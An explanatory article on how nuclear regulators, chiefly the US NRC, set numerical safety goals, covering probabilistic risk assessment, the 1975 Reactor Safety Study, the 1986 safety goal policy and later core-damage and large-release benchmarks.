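# Quantitative safety goals in nuclear power regulation

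## Reactor accidents and how their probability is estimated

A quantitative safety goal is a regulator's statement, in numbers, of how low the risk from a nuclear power plant should be. Some goals limit how often an accident may severely damage a reactor's fuel; once in 10,000 years of operation is a common figure. Others limit releases of radioactive material or the added risk of death to people living near a plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, adopted such goals in 1986, and regulators in Britain, Finland, Japan and elsewhere have their own. Most of these goals are targets rather than legal limits.

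Accident frequency is expressed per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. A fleet of 100 reactors accumulates 100 reactor-years every calendar year, so a goal of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁴ per reactor-year) would allow that fleet about one accident a century. Because observing a single plant cannot verify such a low frequency, regulators rely on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists possible accident sequences and estimates how often each occurs and what it causes. Many countries call it probabilistic safety assessment.

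### Decay heat and the barriers around the fuel

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but they cannot stop the heat that the radioactive fragments of the split atoms give off as they decay. According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a reactor running at 1,000 megawatts still produces 70 megawatts immediately after shutdown. The output may fall to about 2 percent of the original power within an hour and 1 percent within a day, and then declines much more slowly. For a plant that supplies about a million people, La Radioactivité's *The embers of fission …* gives a figure of 190 megawatts one second after shutdown, enough to bring half a tonne of cold water to the boil in one second.

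Water therefore has to keep carrying heat away from the fuel long after the reactor has stopped. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full PRA of nuclear plants, describes two broad ways cooling can fail. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or valve ruptures, the high-pressure water flashes to steam and blows out of the hole, and emergency pumps must replace it. In a transient, an event that need not damage anything, such as the loss of power from the grid, forces the reactor to shut down. If every system for removing decay heat then fails, the remaining water boils away.

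Uncovered fuel heats up quickly. Above roughly 1,000 °C the metal tubes that hold the uranium react with steam, which releases more heat and also hydrogen, a gas that can explode. The fuel itself melts at about 2,800 °C and slumps to the bottom of the reactor vessel.

Even then the public is not necessarily exposed. Radioactive material has to get past the metal tubes, then the steel vessel and its piping, and finally the containment, an almost leaktight building around the reactor. According to the NRC's material on severe accidents, all three barriers must fail before a significant release can occur, although an accident can also bypass the containment, for example through a pipe that leads outside. Water sprays and filters trap radioactive particles inside the building, and many particles settle on its surfaces. The 1975 study assumed that the containment would eventually fail if the core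 melted, most often because the molten mass would melt through the concrete floor into the soil, where most of the material would stay. Steam pressure or flying debris could burst the building sooner, which was less likely but would cause a larger release, with more of it going into the air.

Engineers call this layering defence in depth. A plant has several barriers and safety systems so that no single failure leads to a release, and it is important that these are independent of each other. When General Electric proposed in the 1960s to rely on better emergency cooling in exchange for less demanding containment requirements, Clifford Beck of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, objected that the company undervalued "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". Wellock (2021), the NRC's historian, recounts the exchange in *The origins of The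 Reactor Safety Study*.

### Designing against a fixed list of accidents

In the first decades of nuclear power, regulators gave designers a fixed set of "design-basis" accidents, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe, and required them to show, using pessimistic assumptions and safety margins, that the plant would withstand them. This approach, which engineers call deterministic, did not rely on calculated accident probabilities.

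Under the siting rules, an applicant assumed a large release of radioactive material from the fuel and calculated the dose to a person standing at a set boundary while the cloud passed. The dose could not exceed 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. A rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm, and 100 rem equal one sievert, the unit used outside the United States. Analysts calculate a population's collective dose in person-rem by adding up everyone's individual dose. If 10,000 people each receive 0.1 rem, their collective dose is 1,000 person-rem. Curies and becquerels measure the amount of radioactive material by the number of atoms that decay each second.

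An applicant who met the dose limit had shown that the plant could withstand the accidents on the list. Nobody had to estimate how likely a worse accident was. The NRC's own history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, acknowledges that regulators never directly addressed the question "how safe is safe enough?" or quantified the risk they were accepting.

This was tolerable while engineers believed that the containment would hold in every case. WASH-740, a 1957 study for the AEC, had estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage if emergency cooling and containment both failed. The AEC responded, based on a poll of experts, that the probability was "exceedingly low". In 1966 reviewers realised that a molten core in the new, larger reactors might breach the containment. From then on, the case for safety depended on the accident being improbable,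 so its probability had to be estimated.

Early attempts to estimate accident probabilities went badly. Wellock recounts that one AEC contractor, with little operating data, could only put the frequency of a major accident at or below one per 500 reactor-years, while a second estimate ranged from 10⁻⁸ down to 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. General Electric put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when required at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure that Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called "nonsense". AEC staff thought a failure probability of one in 1,000 was more reasonable for the shutdown system.

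The fixed list omitted some events that could lead to accidents, and more accurate calculations for the events on the list could not correct this. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a US National Academy of Sciences committee found that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi all began with events outside the design basis.

### How a PRA works

The NRC describes a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as a study of what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. Analysts begin with initiating events, the disturbances that could start an accident. For each one, they draw an event tree, which branches forward in time according to whether each safety system works or fails.

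In an invented example, a plant loses power from the grid about once in 20 years, a frequency of 0.05 per reactor-year. Its emergency diesel generators should then start and run the cooling pumps, but they fail 1 time in 100. If they fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can still cool the core, but it fails 4 times in 100. The event tree therefore has three endings: the generators work, the generators fail but the steam-driven pump works, or both fail.

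| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0495 | Core intact |
| Fail | Works | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.96 | 0.00048 | Core intact |
| Fail | Fails | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.04 | 0.00002 | Core damage |

The last line shows a contribution of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one accident in 50,000 reactor-years. Analysts repeat the exercise for every initiating event they can identify and add up the frequencies of the outcomes in which the core is damaged. The sum is the plant's core damage frequency (CDF).

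The failure probabilities in the tree must also be estimated. For a system that has rarely or never failed as a whole, analysts build a fault tree, which works backward from the failure to the component faults that could cause it and combines them using "and" and "or" gates. Bell Labs devised the technique in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. Suppose the plant has two diesels and each fails to start 1 time in 20. If the two faults are independent, both diesels fail together 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time. But contaminated fuel or a shared maintenance error could disable both at once, and if that happens with probability 0.0075, the total becomes the 0.01 used above. An analyst who overlooked this common-cause failure would report a core damage frequency four times too low for this sequence, and nothing in the arithmetic would reveal the mistake. Similarly, the 0.04 for the steam-driven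 pump has to be its chance of failure given that the diesels have already failed, which may be much higher than its chance on an ordinary day.

Everything described so far is part of Level 1, which the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* defines as ending at core damage. Level 2 models how the damaged core and the containment behave to estimate how often radioactive material escapes, and how much. Level 3 adds weather, population and evacuation to estimate illness, deaths and contaminated land.

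In the same invented case, suppose the plant's other event trees add 3 × 10⁻⁵, for a total core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the containment fails badly in one core-damage accident out of ten, the large release frequency (LRF) is 5 × 10⁻⁶. If a person living nearby would have a 1 in 100 chance of dying from such a release, averaged over wind directions and evacuation outcomes, their added risk is 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year. Errors at each level carry over to the next, which adds its own. But a goal stated in deaths requires all three levels, and the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* notes that only a Level 3 analysis can estimate the health risks named in the 1986 policy.

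### Why regulators compare the mean

Each input, such as a 1 in 20 chance that a diesel fails, is uncertain and has a range, so the result is a spread of possible frequencies. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* explains that analysts typically report the mean of this spread and several percentiles.

The spread is usually lopsided. Suppose three values for a core damage frequency are equally plausible: 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The median, or middle value, is 10⁻⁵, but the mean is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, nearly four times higher, because the largest value raises the average far more than the smallest lowers it.

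Many PRAs assume a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. The mean equals the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If 90 percent of the probability lies between one fifth of the median and five times the median, σ is about 0.98 and the mean is 1.6 times the median. If the range extends a factor of 10 each way, the mean is 2.7 times the median, and at a factor of 30 it is about 8.5 times.

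Regulators compare the mean with a target because multiplying the mean by the number of reactor-years gives the expected number of accidents. Means can also be added across accident sequences, which is not generally true of medians. If the median stays the same, a wider range raises the mean, so greater uncertainty makes the target harder to meet, which a cautious regulator may welcome. However, the mean depends heavily on the upper end of the range, where there is the least evidence, so two teams could agree on the median and still disagree on whether the plant meets the goal.

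### Farmer's line and the Reactor Safety Study

Numerical limits on reactor risk were proposed before there were methods for calculating whether a reactor met them. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, dissatisfied with the arbitrary choice of design-basis accidents, proposed considering the whole range of possible accidents. He plotted the frequency of each accident against the size of its release, measured in curies of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope that collects in the thyroid. A line across the chart marked the acceptable limit.

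A simple version of such a line would require an accident ten times larger to be ten times rarer. Farmer drew his line so that large accidents had to be rarer still because, Wellock writes, he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Beattie (1975) later calculated the highest risk to any individual from a reactor that stayed within Farmer's line and suggested that this risk would be negligible.

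AEC staff adopted an informal goal of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for a major accident and 10⁻⁷ for any single scenario. Operating experience was too short to verify such figures. If no accident happens in N reactor-years, statistics can exclude, with 95 percent confidence, only frequencies above about 3/N. By 1975, American plants of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, which excluded only frequencies above about 1.5 accidents per 100 reactor-years. Verifying 10⁻⁶ in the same way would take about three million reactor-years without an accident.

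In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a calculation of accident risk. The AEC's general manager hoped that the work would "bury" WASH-740. The *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team combined event trees with fault trees for two reactors, one of each main American type, and extended the results to a fleet of 100. To estimate the consequences, they computed 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population.

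The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year and found that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. It put the probability of an accident with ten or more early deaths at one in 3 million per reactor-year, and that of the worst case, with 3,300 early deaths, at about one in a billion. The NRC's summary said that, for 100 plants together, an accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American population centre.

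The core-melt figure surprised people inside the AEC, where the usual guess had been one in a million. They were also surprised that small pipe breaks, human errors and common-cause failures contributed more than the large pipe rupture that designers had concentrated on.

Critics attacked the study at once, and the NRC appointed a review panel under H. W. Lewis that included both past critics and past defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but the numbers much less certain than the study implied. They could not tell whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they judged that its error bounds, which Rasmussen's team had set at a factor of five, were "greatly understated".

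The reviewers objected, for example, to how the team estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the core. The probability of a single rod failing was 10⁻⁴. If the rods failed independently, the probability of all three failing was 10⁻¹², but if one failure in a hundred disabled all three, it was 10⁻⁶. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, 10⁻⁹. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the reviewers wrote. The arithmetic mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, some 500 times higher.

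The panel also found the report nearly impossible to follow, and doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team had concluded. Some readers had mistaken the report's medians for means and so underestimated the predicted failure rates. The panel criticized the executive summary most harshly. Its two charts comparing the death tolls of reactor accidents and other hazards counted only people who would die soon after the accident. The latent cancers, 170 a year after a one-in-a-million accident, were in a table several pages later.

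The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, which had made its own reviews of the Reactor Safety Study, disputed the verdict on uncertainty. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study's results were most likely pessimistic and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. By contrast, Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis panel, doubted that anyone could use the study's method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established.

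The NRC partially rejected the study in 1979. The Three Mile Island accident later that year restored much of its standing, because Rasmussen's team had identified the weaknesses that led to the accident. The study had succeeded at ranking dangers, the use of PRA that Lewis and colleagues trusted most. They had warned against using its absolute probabilities uncritically in regulation or public policy, but a regulator needs an absolute probability to compare a plant with a numerical safety goal.

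## The 1986 safety goals of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, led the NRC to adopt numerical safety goals. On 28 March, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators at Unit 2 stopped, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misjudged the situation from their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, wrecking the reactor, but the containment held and people living nearby received only small doses of radiation.

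The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews safety questions for the NRC, had already suggested a numerical limit in 1976 in response to questions from Congress. The interim limit was 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for an accident about as serious as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. Seven weeks after Three Mile Island, the committee recommended that the NRC consider quantitative safety goals for power reactors. According to the NRC's own history, the committee accepted that engineering judgment would often remain the main basis for decisions, but thought numerical goals would provide a standard for that judgment.

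Two inquiries into the accident, a presidential commission under John Kemeny and an NRC group under Mitchell Rogovin, both recommended that the agency explain better how safe it thought reactors should be. The NRC replied that it was ready to set out an explicit policy on its safety philosophy and the trade-off between safety and cost. The NRC's *Task V.A* records that the agency's action plan after the accident included a general approach to acceptable risk and, where the subject reasonably allowed it, quantitative goals.

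### The advisory committee's trial proposal

In October 1980 the committee sent a trial set of goals to the Commission, the appointed members who head the NRC. Most of the rules in the set had an upper limit, above which the risk would be unacceptable, and a lower goal to aim for. The rules covered dangerous conditions inside the reactor, the risk to the most exposed individual, and the total number of deaths in society.

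For the reactor, the committee proposed a goal of less than one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years. It doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than that, because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures were hard to analyse. It therefore added a separate limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted, so that a plant could not rely only on preventing melts.

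The committee used coal as its benchmark for the risk to society. It cited estimates that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which a 1,000-megawatt plant generates in about 14 months at full power. For the same output from nuclear power, it set an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths, equal to the lowest estimate for coal, and a goal of fewer than 2. The limits on early deaths, which occur soon after an accident, were five times stricter.

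The committee also gave extra weight to large accidents. It counted N early deaths in one accident as N^1.2 "equivalent" deaths. An accident that kills 10 people therefore counts as about 16 deaths, and one that kills 1,000 as almost 4,000, whereas a thousand accidents with one death each still count as 1,000. F. R. Farmer had built a similar aversion to large accidents into his line in 1967, but the committee's version was mild and applied only to early deaths.

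A plant that met these limits might still have to be made safer if the improvement was cheap enough, under the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The committee tentatively capped the required spending at $1 million per delayed cancer death prevented and $5 million per equivalent early death prevented. With the exponent, preventing an accident that would certainly kill 1,000 people would justify spending about $20 billion, or $20 million per actual death. To reduce economic losses, a plant should spend up to twice the expected saving. The committee discussed the loss of farmland or an aquifer but proposed no limit on either.

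### Rival proposals from industry

Only the committee formally presented its proposal to the Commission, but others were circulating. Solomon and Nelson (1982), at the RAND research institute, assessed about 90 proposed safety criteria and goals.

The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested a mean risk of death below 10⁻⁵ a year for the most exposed person living near a plant, and less than 0.1 death a year per 1,000 megawatts of capacity. It also proposed less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, reasoning that accidents like the one at Three Mile Island should happen only once in several decades. That interval implies a fleet of a few hundred reactors. The Forum valued safety improvements at $100 per person-rem averted, which it equated with $1 million per life saved.

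Chauncey Starr of EPRI placed more trust in the owners' self-interest. He argued that protecting the investment in a plant may often require more safety than protecting the public does. Three Mile Island fits his argument, since the owners lost a reactor in an accident that did little measurable harm to health. Starr still wanted the NRC to regulate whatever protects the public but not the plant, such as containment and remote siting, and to check that companies acted in their own interest. His upper bound on risk was about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, roughly the level people accept in ordinary life.

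Voin Joksimovic and L. F. O'Donnell of General Atomic, a reactor company, drew limit lines on a chart of accident frequency against consequences. They offered two lines for accidents that cause later cancer deaths. At a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, a "balanced" policy would allow 100 cancer deaths and an "emphasized" policy 0.1. The thousandfold gap depended entirely on how much more society wanted to restrict nuclear risk than other risks.

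### The drafts of 1982 and 1983

After two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, the Commission published a draft policy in February 1982. It kept the committee's core-melt figure of one in 10,000 but dropped the paired limits and the 1.2 exponent. For individuals and nearby populations, the draft limited the added risk of prompt death to 0.1 percent of the existing risk of death from accidents, and the added risk of delayed death to 0.1 percent of the existing risk of death from cancer. Plants that met these guidelines would still have to consider further improvements, at $1,000 per person-rem averted. That is $10 million per life saved, by the Forum's conversion.

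In 1983 the Commission revised the draft and adopted it for a two-year evaluation. It deleted "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) from the goal for society and limited the cost-benefit test mainly to plants that missed one of the numerical objectives. A plant that met them all needed no further analysis. The NRC kept ALARA in its separate rules on radiation exposure, but *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the agency now proposes to remove it from those rules too.

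The commissioners worried about how the public would interpret a number of permitted deaths. "We are discussing acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths," they wrote in the NRC's *Revised Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a draft from January 1983. The draft adds that people accept the risks of driving and swimming, although nobody regards the resulting deaths as acceptable. The commissioners called the objectives "aiming points" that designers and operators should meet where feasible.

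They also said they would not turn the objectives into rules because risk estimates were complex and very uncertain, which raised a "serious question" about whether anyone could verify that a particular plant met a required number. During the evaluation the staff could use the goals to set research priorities or examine existing requirements, but not to license plants. No company had to perform a PRA, and nobody could litigate the goals in a licensing hearing.

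For the evaluation, NRC staff took only a few past decisions that had affected many plants and asked whether the goals would have changed them. Mostly they would not have, but the staff added that the answer depended on how one applied the goals, treated the uncertainties and weighed factors that the goals did not cover. This agreement is weak evidence, because an analyst with so much freedom can often reach the decision that the agency has already made.

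A steering group of senior staff proposed several changes, and the advisory committee supported many of them. Both wanted to prevent any single safety issue or type of accident from using up more than about 10 percent of any objective. The committee also feared that cost-benefit analysis would dominate decisions, and that the policy put too little emphasis on defence in depth. In early 1986 the staff suggested not stating the numerical health objectives separately in the policy. The committee disagreed, and the Commission kept them.

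### What the Commission adopted

The Commission agreed on the final text in June 1986, two months after the Chernobyl accident, and published it that August. The policy has two qualitative goals:

- Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from the operation of nuclear plants.
- The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by viable competing technologies, and should not add significantly to other risks in society.

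The NRC set two quantitative health objectives (QHOs) for judging whether plants achieve these goals. For an average individual near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the total risk of prompt death from other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed. For the population near a plant, the risk of death from cancer caused by the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the total risk of cancer death from all other causes.

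To compare these percentages with a PRA, an analyst has to convert them into yearly probabilities. In 1980 accidents of all kinds killed about 105,000 people in the United States, out of a population of about 227 million. That is 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year, or about 5 in 10,000. Cancer killed about 416,000, or 1.8 × 10⁻³ per person, which rounds to 2 in 1,000. Taking 0.1 percent of each rounded rate gives the working numbers:

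| | Background risk per year | Multiplied by 0.001 | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 in 10 million |
| Cancer death | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 in a million |

The objective for cancer is four times looser only because cancer kills about four times as many Americans as accidents do. The advisory committee had also been stricter about early death than about cancer, but it had chosen its factor of five deliberately.

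The policy was never a regulation. It does not replace the NRC's rules or excuse a plant from them, and it cannot be the sole basis for a licensing decision. Travers (2001), then the NRC's executive director for operations, wrote in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy's main influence had been on the guidelines for deciding whether existing plants need new safety measures.

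### Who counts as a neighbour

For prompt death, "near" means within one mile of the site boundary, because consequence calculations showed the highest risk there. An analyst averages the estimated risks of everyone who lives in that zone. If nobody lives within a mile, the policy requires the analyst to assume that someone lives one mile away. Under the 1983 text, the analyst would have started measuring from the nearest actual resident, which would have favored remote sites more.

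The zone for cancer extends 10 miles. The drafts had used 50 miles, which covers an area about 25 times larger. Since people far from a plant usually receive lower doses, including them lowers the average and makes the objective easier to meet. The steering group therefore preferred 10 miles, and Harold Denton, who headed the NRC's reactor regulation office, suggested 1 mile. The Commission justified 10 miles by stating that most of the significant exposure would occur within that distance. Three years earlier it had defended 50 miles on similar grounds, saying that the area would receive a substantial fraction of the exposure.

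This objective limits the average risk per person, not the number of deaths, although the Commission called it a population objective. Suppose 10,000 people live within 10 miles of one plant and 250,000 within 10 miles of another, and both plants add exactly 2 in a million to each resident's yearly risk of dying from cancer. Over 40 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.8 near the first plant and 20 near the second, yet both comply. The calculation excludes deaths beyond 10 miles. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the objective was for this reason an individual goal, not a societal one. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) misreported it as a limit on "the number of cancer deaths".

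### What the final policy left out

The Commission removed two numbers that had been in both drafts. One was the figure of $1,000 per person-rem for judging safety improvements, and the other was the core-melt objective of one in 10,000 reactor-years. The core-melt objective was the only number in the drafts that an analyst could check without modelling the spread of radioactive material and its effects on health.

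| | Committee, 1980 | Draft, 1982 | Trial policy, 1983 | Final policy, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone for the cancer objective | Most exposed individuals | 50 miles | 50 miles | 10 miles |
| Core melt per reactor-year | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴, subordinate to the health objectives | No number |
| Value of safety improvements | $1 million or $5 million per death averted | $1,000 per person-rem | $1,000 per person-rem, mainly if an objective is missed | No number |
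| Extra weight for large accidents | Exponent of 1.2 | None | None | None |

The Commission replaced the core-melt objective with a promise to pursue "reasonable assurance" that severe core damage "will not occur at a U.S. nuclear power plant". The new wording contains no number that analysts could use in a calculation, but it is stricter than the objective it replaced. At a core-melt frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, about 100 reactors running for 40 years would have roughly a one in three chance of at least one melt.

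The Commission proposed one plant-level guideline for the staff to examine further, a mean frequency below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for a large release of radioactive material. It did not define "large". This guideline could be stricter than the objective for prompt death, as the invented plant in the previous section shows. The added risk of death to its neighbours was 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, a tenth of the objective's limit, but its large release frequency was 5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, five times the guideline. The NRC worked for years afterwards on which plant-level number to use as a substitute for the health objectives.

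Two commissioners who voted for the policy thought that it did not go far enough, and the NRC printed their views with it. James Asselstine wanted a standard requiring that the containment fail in fewer than one in 100 severe core damage accidents. He observed that the industry had been citing its containments to distance itself from Chernobyl, but that neither the industry nor the Commission would commit to a level of performance. He also believed that the goals had been written with existing plants' performance in mind, and that future plants should do better. Frederick Bernthal wanted goals that the public could understand, stated for the whole country. He proposed that severe core damage occur no more than once in 100 years on average, and an accident with substantial damage outside the plant no more than once in 1,000 years. For a fleet of about 100 reactors, his limit on core damage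 equals 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the figure his colleagues had just deleted.

The 1983 text already excluded sabotage, along with the theft or diversion of nuclear material, because there was no basis for measuring the risk. A PRA can use past failures to estimate how often a diesel generator fails, but an attacker chooses which equipment to disable and may disable the backup as well. The Commission said it would do everything necessary to keep such risks very low, but did not say how low. Meeting the objectives therefore shows only that the risk from accidents is small. The 1983 text also left out the rest of the nuclear fuel cycle, because the NRC had studied those risks separately and found them quite small.

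### How the policy treats uncertainty

The Commission chose to compare mean estimates with the objectives, but added that it was still necessary to understand the uncertainties. Many of these came from a lack of experience with severe accidents. Experts had a limited understanding of how a melting core behaves, how radioactive material moves through the plant, and what loads a containment can withstand. The Commission expected decision-makers to balance the calculated results with deterministic arguments and to decide how much confidence the results deserved.

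The policy does not set a required level of confidence that a plant meets the goals. In March 1986 the advisory committee had complained that it saw no appropriate guidance on how to include uncertainty in decisions, and the final text did little to supply it. Bernthal wanted plants to meet the goal for off-site consequences even after a conservative allowance for uncertainty. Without such a rule, two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a plant passes when its PRA has a mean just below the objective and an upper range far above it.

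### Is 0.1 percent low enough?

The Commission chose 0.1 percent by judgment rather than calculation. It considered the ratio low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about the plant. It also noted that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant, so the figure was not meant to mark where significant risk begins.

The 1983 draft argues more specifically that the permitted increase in cancer deaths would be a small fraction of their normal variation from year to year. In a town of 50,000 people, cancer kills about 100 a year, and that number varies by about 10 through chance alone. The objective allows an average of 0.1 extra deaths a year, about 1% of that variation. No one could detect such an increase in the town's death records, so no one could use them to check whether the plant complies. Only a PRA can do that, and no method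 for assessing reactor risk quantitatively had existed until the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, as David Okrent, a member of the advisory committee, noted in his 1987 article on the goals in *Science*.

The comparison with yearly variation is less convincing for accidents, because the deaths would not be spread evenly over the years. An average of 0.1 deaths a year could mean one chance in 10,000 each year of an accident that eventually kills 1,000 of the town's 50,000 residents. That risk would just meet the objective, but few residents would regard 1,000 deaths from an accident as part of the normal variation in cancer deaths. The committee's exponent was meant to give more weight to such concentrated harm, but it covered only early deaths, and the Commission did not adopt it.

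The Three Mile Island accident is difficult to reconcile with the claim that a plant's neighbours would have no special concern. More than 100,000 people left the area during the accident, although official dose estimates suggested that it would cause at most one or two deaths from cancer. An objective stated in deaths gives almost no weight to such an accident. The Commission acknowledged in the final policy that severe core damage could lead to evacuations, contaminated property and a loss of public confidence, but it set no numerical goals for these effects.

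The 0.1 percent limit also does not test the second qualitative goal, which compares nuclear power with competing ways of generating electricity. That comparison requires the total number of deaths each source causes for the same amount of electricity, which the advisory committee had estimated for coal in 1980. The cancer objective covers only people who live within 10 miles of a plant, and it does not depend on how many people live there. Meeting both objectives therefore does not show whether a nuclear plant is safer than a coal plant.

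## Core damage and large release frequencies as substitutes for health objectives

Only a Level 3 PRA can show whether a particular plant meets the 1986 health objectives. The NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure for Future Plant* (2007) describes the calculations. To estimate early deaths, analysts usually add up the dose a person receives in the first week from the passing cloud, contaminated ground and inhaled particles. They assume nobody dies below a threshold dose, which for bone marrow is 150 rem by default. To estimate cancer deaths, they add up doses over 50 years, including those from food. The results depend on how quickly people evacuate and when the authorities relocate residents or destroy crops.

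An owner would also have to keep this model up to date as the plant changed. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a paper for an advanced-reactor advocacy group, warns that this may be impractical. The NRC and its advisory committee therefore looked for quantities an analyst could calculate without modelling anything beyond the plant. Core damage frequency (CDF) needs only a Level 1 PRA, and the frequency of large releases needs only part of Level 2.

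### The hierarchy of 1987

In January 1987 NRC staff proposed a plan for applying the policy. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found it unsuitable and in May suggested arranging the goals in four levels, as the NRC's history recounts:

| Level | Objective |
|---|---|
| 1 | The two qualitative goals of 1986 |
| 2 | The two quantitative health objectives |
| 3 | A large release less than once in a million reactor-years |
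| 4 | A core melt less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, at "all but a few existing plants" |
| 4 | A large release in fewer than one core melt out of ten |
| 4 | A standard for how well the plant is run, still to be developed |

The committee wanted the staff to use the hierarchy to judge whether the regulations were adequate, with PRAs of a sample of plants as evidence. It did not want the staff to pass or fail individual plants.

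The limits at Levels 3 and 4 do not match. A plant that just met both Level 4 limits would have a large release frequency of 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, ten times the Level 3 limit. To meet the Level 3 limit as well, its containment would have to prevent a large release in 99 out of 100 core melts, which is close to the standard Commissioner Asselstine wanted in 1986.

The standard for operation was never quantified. The committee considered this standard essential because PRAs mainly reflected a plant's design. The Commission agreed that good operation was vital, but treated it as a major source of uncertainty that nobody could quantify in the same way.

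The Commission supported the hierarchy in November 1987 and gave detailed directions in June 1990. It wrote that a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 a year "appears to be a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations meant to prevent accidents. The Commission had deleted this figure in 1986 and now restored it with a lower status. It told the staff not to impose any of the subsidiary numbers as requirements, because PRA results were still too uncertain.

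For the next generation of conventional reactors, they also accepted a limit of 0.1 on the conditional containment failure probability, which is the chance that the containment fails once the core is damaged. The staff had to apply the limit without discouraging accident prevention, which a limit on a ratio can do. For example, a design might have a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ and a containment that fails in one out of ten core damage accidents. If an engineer eliminates half of these accidents, all from among those in which the containment would have held, the core damage frequency falls to 5 × 10⁻⁶ while the containment failure frequency stays at 10⁻⁶. The plant is safer, but the ratio has doubled to 0.2 and now exceeds the limit.

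The Commission therefore let the staff consider deterministic alternatives. In 1993 it approved one to complement the ratio for "passive" designs, which rely on natural forces such as gravity for emergency cooling. Under this alternative, the containment should stay leaktight for about 24 hours after core damage begins in the more likely severe accidents. Reactor designers had meanwhile set themselves a core damage goal of 10⁻⁵. The Commission praised this goal but refused to make it a requirement.

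### The failed definition of a large release

Level 3 needed a definition of a "large" release. In 1989 the staff proposed counting any release that could cause an early death outside the plant. Whether a release can do so depends partly on the site, so the Commission asked for a definition based on the release alone. It knew that a limit of 10⁻⁶ was stricter than the health objectives but believed that the difference was within a factor of ten. Taylor (1990), in *Formulation of a Large Release Definition and Supporting Rationale*, recommended developing a new definition based on the amount of radioactive material that could kill at least one person at a representative site.

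By 1992 the staff had fallen back on a definition of a large release that did not specify an amount. It covered any accident with severe core damage, a breach of the reactor's cooling system, and early failure or significant bypass of the containment. David Ward, the advisory committee's chairman, wrote that the committee agreed to its use on a trial basis.

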